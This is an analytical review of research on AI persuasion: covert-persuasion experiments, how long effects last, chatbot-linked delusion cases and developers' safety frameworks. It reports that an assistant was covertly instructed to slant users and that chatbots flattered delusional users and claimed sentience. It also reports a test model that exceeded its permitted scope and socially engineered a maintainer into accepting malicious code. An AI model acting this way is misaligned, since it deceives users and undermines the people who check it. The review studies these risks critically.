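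The covert effect may have consisted mostly of recent, short-lived changes. It was 0.099 SD among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had done so in the past seven days. People chose when to discuss money, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but rapid fading would produce this pattern. The weekly surveys also showed no build-up over the eight weeks.

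The hidden instruction had a downside for the assistant's provider. People in the covert group found the assistant slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 SD, although they used it just as much during the experiment. A company whose assistant argued more often would probably persuade more people, but it would also annoy more of them and be easier to catch.

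### The pilot on social media

Before this experiment, Velez and colleagues had tested the same platform on another subject, and in that study they did follow up with participants. For about a week in July 2026, they paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account.

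The table shows how much more favourable the first group's answers were, in standard deviations. The differences in the last column and the bottom row could be due to chance.

| | During the pilot | 3 weeks later | 5 to 8 weeks later | 9 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five questions | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Too much social media harms young people's mental health | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.03 |
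| Scientists agree that social media is harmful | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Children under 16 should not be allowed on it | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.00 |

The overall effect fits a constant half-life of about three and a half weeks, which would mean it fades more slowly than the effect of advertisements. After nine weeks, 16 per cent of the effect remained, but the margin of error runs from zero to nearly two-thirds. Changes in answers about what scientists think seem to have lasted best, and views on a ban hardly changed. The other AI experiments also found that changes in beliefs about facts lasted longer than changes in opinions about policy, although differences this small between single questions may be noise.

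The assistant's persuasion was hidden in both the pilot and the main experiment, but the effect was five times as large in the pilot, where people had a reason to talk about the subject. So the assistant was less effective in the main experiment mainly because it had few conversations in which it could say much, not because its persuasion was hidden.

### Conversations people start themselves

How well this limit protects people depends on what they talk about. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, for one week in September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations, and only one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. A company that wanted to change votes through an assistant would have very few chances, even six weeks before the midterm elections.

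People talk to chatbots about their own lives more often than about elections. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16 per cent of American adults had used AI for social companionship and 24 per cent for mental health. In Britain, an estimated 8 per cent use it for emotional purposes every week. Anthropic estimated that 2.9 per cent of Claude conversations involve emotional support, advice or companionship, nearly six times the share about elections.

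Suppose Marta asks an assistant whether to give up her job to look after her mother. Her question involves how much she owes her family, so an assistant with a hidden preference for independence over duty could express it without changing the subject. It could do the same when she asks about a quarrel with her sister or how strict to be with her son. Because a value applies to many situations, an assistant would have far more chances to influence Marta's values than her views on a policy.

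The basic income experiment did not test influence by a companion or adviser, so its low exposure is weak evidence about them, though it is good evidence about a general assistant that promotes one political cause. Such an adviser would not necessarily succeed, however. Marta knows her mother and has probably thought about duty for years, whereas many participants had hardly thought about basic income. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could find a consistent slant by sending the same questions to different versions.

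### The search for effects outside experiments

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found hardly any signs that AI is changing public opinion, as one might expect it to if it can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of the spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have done better than their polls if the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign.

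This is weak evidence about AI conversations, because an advertisement made by AI is still an advertisement. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact just before a general election was zero, so AI may only have made ineffective messages cheaper to produce. A four-point polling error can also have many causes, and the polls would already have included anyone who changed sides earlier in the year.

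The campaigns that used chatbots to text with voters are a closer comparison. In one of them, 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those continued for an hour or more. If the chatbot had persuaded 10 per cent of everyone who replied, as GPT-4o did in the British experiments, it would have gained 170 votes for every 100,000 voters targeted, too few to detect in an election result. The low response rate explains why the campaign achieved little, but it doesn't show that the conversations were ineffective.

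Tadepalli also points to covert propaganda from Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none got past the second level of a six-level scale of how far such material spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Here too, the AI had no audience, so we can't judge from these failures how persuasive it would have been with one.

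Simon (2026) had made the argument about attention two months earlier, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Simon supports the point about attention with cost estimates by Zhongren Chen and colleagues. They estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI therefore lowers the total cost by only about a quarter to a half, even though its arguments cost almost nothing to produce.

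Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, weighs the same conflict for the research organisation Forethought. Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people, and rates current AI's persuasive skill somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. In making this estimate, Linch gives more weight to the scarcity of real-world effects than to the experiments. But Linch also thinks experiments may understate what the models can do, partly because researchers follow ethical rules that a real manipulator would ignore.

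In the main example, researchers from Zurich ran a study on Reddit without telling the users. They had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The AI's accounts changed people's minds more successfully than about 98 per cent of human users. In an earlier OpenAI test, where paid raters judged the same kind of written arguments, the model outperformed only about 78 per cent of people. In some of the Reddit posts, the AI pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

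The Reddit result doesn't contradict Tadepalli or Simon, because people post on that forum to hear counterarguments. It suggests that strong effects can occur outside experiments when the audience is already willing to listen. Velez and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. They randomly assigned voters to groups and found that a full conversation moved one group by 21 percentage points, while passing remarks hardly moved another. None of this evidence shows how long people kept their new opinions.

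Elections and polls are also poor ways to detect rare changes. If a chatbot transformed one user in 10,000, no poll would show it. Families, doctors and journalists would report such cases one at a time.

### Delusions that grew over weeks

Many such reports have appeared since 2025, usually under the name "AI psychosis". Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions", because psychosis is a broader condition that can also include hallucinations and disorganised thought. They quote the psychiatric definition of a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence.

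Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025 are one of the best-documented cases. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Brooks came to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. After nearly a month, he realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion and tried to report it to OpenAI to protect others.

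Brooks's beliefs changed radically, but his values may not have changed at all. Someone who wants to protect people and believes that only he can save them will put everything else aside. After the delusion collapsed, Brooks wanted to protect other users, which looks like the same concern guided by accurate beliefs.

Doctors have described cases with a clearer medical background:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his 30s whose behaviour had become more and more disturbed over one week. Drugs had set off a manic episode. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice.
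- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had been confused and unable to sleep for seven days and was hearing voices. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had told her that a boy returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, and doctors looked for a physical illness.
- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, treated a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. During the first weeks of treatment he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot, and he improved little.

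The third man's delusions began before his evenings with the chatbot, so it can't have caused them, though it may have made treatment harder. In the first case, the drugs alone could have caused the mania. The girl's three months of messages came before her symptoms, but an illness may also have preceded them.

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or whose families said so. Many came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,600 per person, whereas a conversation in the conspiracy experiments had six. With the help of another AI, the researchers found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and in about a fifth of their messages the chatbots presented themselves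 as sentient.

One of these users planned to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Another, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to be killed, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Across all the logs, conversations tended to continue much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become affectionate.

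The problem persists in newer chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) took 677 stretches of conversation from the logs of 18 such users and had current models write the next replies. The models still produced behaviour typical of these spirals. The test did not measure whether anyone believed the replies.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes a minority of users who drift towards strange convictions over days or weeks, not in one short conversation, and notes that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Some of these users have what they call a spiritual awakening, which doctors don't count as an illness. Their experiences sound like those of the religious converts William James described, except that James's converts usually named the hour of their conversion.

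### How often it happens

The people in the chat logs volunteered because something had gone wrong, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without evidence of delusions. The logs therefore can't show how many others talked just as long and came to no harm. The letters to the newspaper about sudden transformations have the same limitation.

The closest thing to a count of AI psychosis cases comes from medical records. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports that 28 of 215,712 people receiving mental health care were classified as having it, or about one in 7,700. Their median age was 27.5, and 19 were male. In another 28 patients, AI appeared only in the content of psychotic beliefs, as radio and television have in the past.

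The figure of one in 7,700 comes from a search that covered patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot, so it doesn't measure the risk of using one. The search also missed anyone who never saw a doctor, such as someone who recovered alone after a month, and anyone whose doctor didn't ask about chatbots. The true rate could be much higher among heavy users and much lower among all users.

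Even a complete count of psychotic episodes among chatbot users would include some that chatbots didn't cause. Suppose that 3 people in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, whether or not they use chatbots. Ten million regular users would then have 3,000 episodes a year. Even if chatbots had no effect on anybody, many of these people would tell a chatbot about their new beliefs, and their families would find alarming transcripts. To find out how many episodes chatbots add, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use them.

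*Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Most reports lack a structured psychiatric assessment, and their information about earlier illness often comes from the patients or the media. A chatbot might start a delusion, strengthen one that was already forming, or only become part of its content. Most reports also lack a long follow-up, so it is unclear how many people kept their new beliefs after they stopped talking to the chatbot.

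## How much one AI conversation could change a person for good

Nobody has measured how one AI conversation affects a person's values a year later. The closest evidence comes from experiments on policy views, which measured both how much people's views changed and how much of that change remained months later. With a few assumptions, their results give a rough estimate of the average lasting change and an upper limit on how many people could have changed a great deal.

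### An estimate for a whole population

The average lasting effect on a population is the product of three numbers:

lasting effect = share reached × immediate effect × retained share

Suppose an AI talks with every adult in Marta's town about the refugee hostel, and is as persuasive as the newer models that argued about policy with British participants. It would move people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. About 14 per cent of that shift would remain after about ten months, leaving the town 1.9 points more favourable to the hostel. Marta might go from 30 to 32, which she wouldn't notice, but a shift of that size across the town could decide a close local vote.

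In ordinary use, far fewer people have such a conversation. In the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, almost the same as in Britain. The assistant's hidden remarks moved the people who saw them by only about 2.4 points.

| Situation | Share reached | Immediate effect on those reached | Retained share | Lasting effect on everyone |
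|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a full conversation | 100% | 12.9 points | 14% | 1.8 points |
| An assistant makes passing remarks for eight weeks | 51% | 2.4 points | 14% | 0.2 points |
| A campaign's chatbot texts voters, and a few reply | 1.7% | 12.9 points | 14% | 0.03 points |

The 51 per cent refers to people who answered the final survey. The lower two rows use the retained share from full conversations, since those cases had no ten-month follow-up. The last row also depends on the assumption that people who reply to a campaign's texts are as easy to persuade as paid participants, who may be unusually easy to persuade. When Velez and colleagues tested their two models on a paid survey site, single conversations about basic income moved people by 0.56 and 0.82 SD, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters they had recruited by email.

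The largest assumption is that values change as easily as views on policy. The debaters chose policies on which they expected to be persuasive, and many participants had probably never thought hard about them. Marta has weighed her family's safety against the needs of strangers for most of her life. I expect her values to move less than her view of the hostel, so 1.8 points is probably too high for values, but no experiment has tested this.

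### Fitting a decay curve

The two-part formula that described election advertising also works for AI conversations about policy:

r(t) = f + (1 − f) · 2^(−t/h)

By ten months, practically all of the fading part should have gone, so f is about 0.14. In Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect was left after one month. Taking the middle of that range gives

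0.39 = 0.14 + 0.86 × 2^(−30/h)

so h is about 17 days. A conversation's effect on policy views would then consist of a large part that halves every two and a half weeks and a small part that hardly fades within a year.

The curve has two unknowns and was fitted to two measurements, so it was bound to fit, and the fit is no evidence that the formula is right. The measurements also come from different models and different participants. Given the margin of error at ten months, f could be anywhere from 0.03 (a half-life of 21 days) to 0.26 (12 days). A better test is whether the curve predicts results that weren't used to fit it.

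| Outcome | Time | Predicted share left | Observed share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | 78% | 21% (11% by the planned analysis) |
| Support for refugees, role play | 2 weeks | 62% | 77%, could be zero |
| Moral inclinations, chatbots with principles | 2 weeks | 62% | 57% and 83% |
| Views on social media | 3 weeks | 50% | 60% |
| Views on social media | 9 weeks | 20% | 16%, could be zero |
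| Belief in own conspiracy theory | 2 months | 21% | about 100% |

The curve predicts the results quite well for social media and moral inclinations, but badly for warmth and conspiracy theories. Lira Luttges and colleagues also combined their one-week follow-up with a second one, for a total of 1,467 people. In the combined data, the effect on warmth was 0.12 SD, about a quarter of its size straight after the conversations and still far below the curve's prediction.

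Part of that gap could come from the shape of the curve, which isn't based on any data from the first month. The opinion pieces on railways and taxes lost half their effect within ten days and then almost nothing over the next three weeks. But no single curve that only falls can fit all the results, whatever its shape. The effect on warmth was down to 21 per cent after one week, while the effect on policy views was still at 39 per cent after a month and the effect on conspiracy beliefs had barely faded after two months.

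The donations to Save the Children are consistent with the curve, which predicts that 14 per cent of the AI's lead over the canvassers, or about 2 pence, would remain after four and a half months. The estimated lead was 1.4 pence, with a margin of error from −2.2 to 5.0, so the experiment could not distinguish normal fading from a complete loss.

A change in values might follow any of these patterns. If a conversation gives Marta a reason she still finds convincing later, the change might last the way a corrected belief does. If the conversation mainly leaves her feeling warmer towards strangers, most of the change could be gone in a week.

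### A ceiling on large changes

An average of 1.9 points could conceal a few people whose views changed completely. Suppose 1,000 people have the conversation, and ten months later they have moved by 1,900 points between them. Each person who moved by 50 points or more uses up at least 50 of those points, so there can be at most 38 such people, or 3.8 per cent. Mathematicians call this Markov's inequality. For a quantity X that is never negative and has average μ,

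P(X ≥ a) ≤ μ/a

At the top of the margin of error, where the average is 3.3 points, the ceiling rises to 6.6 per cent.

The figure of 38 people in 1,000 is an upper limit, not an estimate. It would be reached only if those 38 people each moved by exactly 50 points and the other 962 did not move at all. If everyone moved by 1.9 points instead, the average would be the same, but nobody would have changed by a large amount.

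The calculation also assumes that the conversation moved nobody in the opposite direction. If it irritated one person in ten and moved them 10 points the wrong way, the remaining people must have moved by 2,900 points in total to produce the same average, and the ceiling becomes 5.8 per cent. The follow-up results are also incomplete, because only 2,782 of the roughly 4,055 people in the three policy experiments answered. Someone whose life had changed drastically might well have stopped filling in surveys.

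A 50-point move on a question about taxes would not amount to a change of values. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it straight after talking with the AI, and presumably few of them felt they had become different people.

### Ruling out a rare effect

A ceiling of 3.8 per cent does not rule out an effect on one person in 10,000, which would be 30,000 people among 300 million users. If each of them moved by 50 points, the average across all users would rise by 0.005 points, which no experiment could detect.

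Researchers would have to look for individual cases to rule out such a rate. Suppose they follow n people after an AI conversation and find that none has changed greatly. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding no cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

| People followed up, with no cases found | Highest rate still plausible |
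|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,782 | 1 in 930 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The second row uses the number of people in the ten-month follow-up on policy views. Even if all of them had talked with an AI and none had been transformed, a rate of one in 1,000 would still be possible. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 people who answer the follow-up, or about 44,000 at the start if the same share drops out. A study of that size would be expensive but feasible, since the 2025 experiments on policy views recruited 76,977 people.

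The harder problem, as with counts of psychosis, is that some people change greatly in any year without an AI's help, so researchers would need a control group. If 10 adults in 10,000 change this much anyway and AI conversations raise that to 11, an experiment would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Only a company with a widely used chatbot could run a study that large, by comparing users of two versions.

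### Limits that a better persuader would still face

All these figures describe models from 2025 and 2026. A more persuasive AI would raise both the average and the ceiling on large changes, so the 3.8 per cent does not apply to stronger systems.

Several obstacles have little to do with the persuader's skill. An AI first has to get people's attention, as Simon stresses, and after the conversation they go back to the same friends, newspapers and habits. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez, predicts that most people will go on following little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will stay hard to achieve on a large scale. Velez also worked on the basic income experiment.

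The formula for the population estimate supports this view up to a point. People who start in the middle of a 100-point scale can move by 50 points at most, so perfect persuasion would have only about four times the immediate effect of current models. Raising the share of people who talk to the AI from 1.7 to 100 per cent would multiply the estimate by 59. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about digital media in general, where how many people see something varies much more than how persuasive it is.

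An AI that argues harder may even lose some of its audience. Velez and colleagues took conversations in which their assistant had slipped in a remark and had it answer the opening messages again, this time with instructions to persuade openly. A program that predicts which replies users prefer scored the openly persuasive replies 0.41 SD lower than the originals.

Larger models are also modestly more persuasive. If the trend in the 2025 experiments holds, a model trained with a hundred times the computation would shift people's views by about 3.2 points more. Less than half a point of that gain would remain after ten months if the same share of the effect lasted as it does now. Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear link between size and persuasiveness among models that developers had fully trained themselves. But training methods made a large difference, and they could continue to improve.

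The weak step in the argument is the estimate of the retained share, the part of the initial change that lasts. The person may return to old surroundings however skilled the persuader is, but a skilled persuader could choose arguments whose effects last after the return, as the effects of refuting conspiracy theories apparently did. It could also persuade the person to change those surroundings, for example by joining a group. The lasting effect would be 7 points if perfect persuasion left the retained share at 14 per cent, and 25 points if it raised the share to 50 per cent.

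### The case for superhuman persuasion

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that AI's social influence is within the human range today but could soon far exceed that of the best humans, and considers this one of the most important AI capabilities to worry about. One danger Linch lists is a change of values, in which AI locks in preferences that people would not have reached through better reflection. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general intelligence.

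The results against champion debaters lend this some support, and there is no obvious reason why the most persuasive human so far should mark the limit. But the debaters were trying to change strangers' views on policy through typed text. Linch's examples of peak human persuasion are Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton talking politics in person. No experiment has compared an AI with people like that in the settings where they excelled.

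In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any trickery. Binder argues that the easiest way to get people to do something is to find something that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. A financial market maker earns money by buying from people who want to sell now and selling later to people who want to buy, and everyone gains. An AI could likewise search for actions that benefit both the person and whoever controls the AI. Because a very intelligent system would be extremely good at this search, Binder thinks honest persuasion alone could be substantially superhuman, and manipulation would add to it.

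That seems plausible for actions, but it has little bearing on values. Binder's method works because it doesn't change people's aims. If an AI shows Marta that renting her spare room to a refugee would pay her mortgage, she may do it gladly and care about strangers no more than before.

More relevant to values are the things that experiments have hardly tried:

- Voice and video. Most trials used typed text, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and careful listening added nothing.
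- Personal data. Telling a model about the user added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments. Those models had at most a person's opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that Marta has used for two years would know about her mother, her debts and what she regrets.
- Choice of target. Researchers assign people to conversations at random. A manipulator would choose.

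The last of these could matter most. Religious converts often had months of unnoticed preparation, and the Unification Church did best with people who had few ties elsewhere. Suppose one person in 1,000 is at a point in their life where the right conversation would transform them. If an AI could use chat histories to pick out a group in which one person in 20 was ready, it would succeed 50 times as often as it would by talking to people at random, without being any more persuasive. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that an AI can recognise such people. However, the obstacles of attention and surroundings are weakest for this group, who are already talking to the AI and have few ties elsewhere.

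So there are good reasons to expect the average effect of a single conversation to stay small for a while, even as models improve. They are much weaker reasons to expect large changes to stay as rare as they are now.

### A single act or lasting loyalty

Much of the harm an AI could do by persuasion does not require anybody to change for long. If Tom transfers his savings to a fraudster at three o'clock, it makes no difference to the fraudster that Tom regrets it at four. The retained share drops out of the formula:

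number of acts = people contacted × share who engage × share who comply

If a fraudster's AI contacts 100,000 people, 1 per cent engage and 2 per cent of those pay, it gets 20 payments. In the donation experiment, a harmless version of this, the AI got about six more people in every 100 to give something than the professional canvassers did. The effect on giving later faded, but Save the Children already had the money.

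An AI may need only a small act from a person, such as an approval. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports an incident from the institute's own testing in the summer of 2026. A model that was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted scope and used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source software project to get them to accept malicious code. The model needed the maintainer's approval only once and didn't have to change what they cared about. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a related worry that an AI with its own aims could sway the people whose job is to check it.

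A vote is also a single act, so the timing of the conversation matters. On the fitted curve, if a conversation moves someone by 12.9 points, about 10 points of that shift would remain after a week, but only about 2 after ten months. An AI campaign would therefore do best just before an election, unless party loyalties cancelled the effect, as they apparently did for canvassers.

Some plans do need a lasting change in the person, because an employee who leaks documents every month, or an official who keeps protecting an AI from regulation, has to stay willing when friends object and the risks become clear. In the cases where people became devoted to a cause, they had much more than one conversation. Unification Church members attended weeks of workshops and then lived with the group, yet only 4 per cent of London workshop guests were full-time members after two years. Allan Brooks exchanged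 messages with ChatGPT for nearly a month before his delusion collapsed.

It is not clear how the effects of repeated AI conversations add up. Three climate messages persuaded no more strongly than one. In the basic income experiment, the third of people with the most natural openings had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's views moved no further. Ten conversations that would each leave a 1.8-point change on their own may therefore not leave 18 points in total. Two brief remarks are a poor test of a daily companion, though, and researchers have only begun to collect better data. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers records of 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI in four separate waves, including how convinced they were each time.

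The two kinds of threat can also be linked. A single act, such as signing up for a daily chat, moving to another city or leaving a spouse, changes whom a person talks to afterwards. An AI trying to win Marta's loyalty could use its first conversation to persuade her to take such a step, and the conversations that followed could then change her values.

### What developers' safety frameworks say

The large AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably be expected to result.

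If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to develop safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing it to the public. The framework also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends no stronger security because harm from manipulation would build up relatively slowly and society could defend itself in other ways. That reasoning fits a slow shift in public opinion better than it fits fraud or malicious code, which can cause harm the same day.

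Google calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as substantial or how long it must last. The wording refers to beliefs and behaviour but not to values. Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit a model, and covers models that act against their developers' wishes separately. Google DeepMind (2026) reports using its manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro.

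OpenAI took the opposite course in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the one big change he was definitely not okay with. He thinks a company that prepares only for dangers it can describe in detail will miss others. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas with risk tiers, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

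xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports the result of an actual test, a word game called MakeMeSay. Grok had to get another AI to say a secret word within 15 turns, without using the word itself or letting the other AI guess it. It won 8 per cent of the games, down from 13 per cent for an earlier Grok model. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it did badly even at such a simple game.

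The game involves no people and no changes of mind. Grok 4.20 was also one of the six models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested against debaters and canvassers. On average, those models had a larger effect on real people than any human group did. A model can evidently do badly at the word game and still belong to a group of models that persuades better than humans do, so a low score is weak evidence of safety. A more informative test would have the model talk with people about something that matters to them and question those people again months later.
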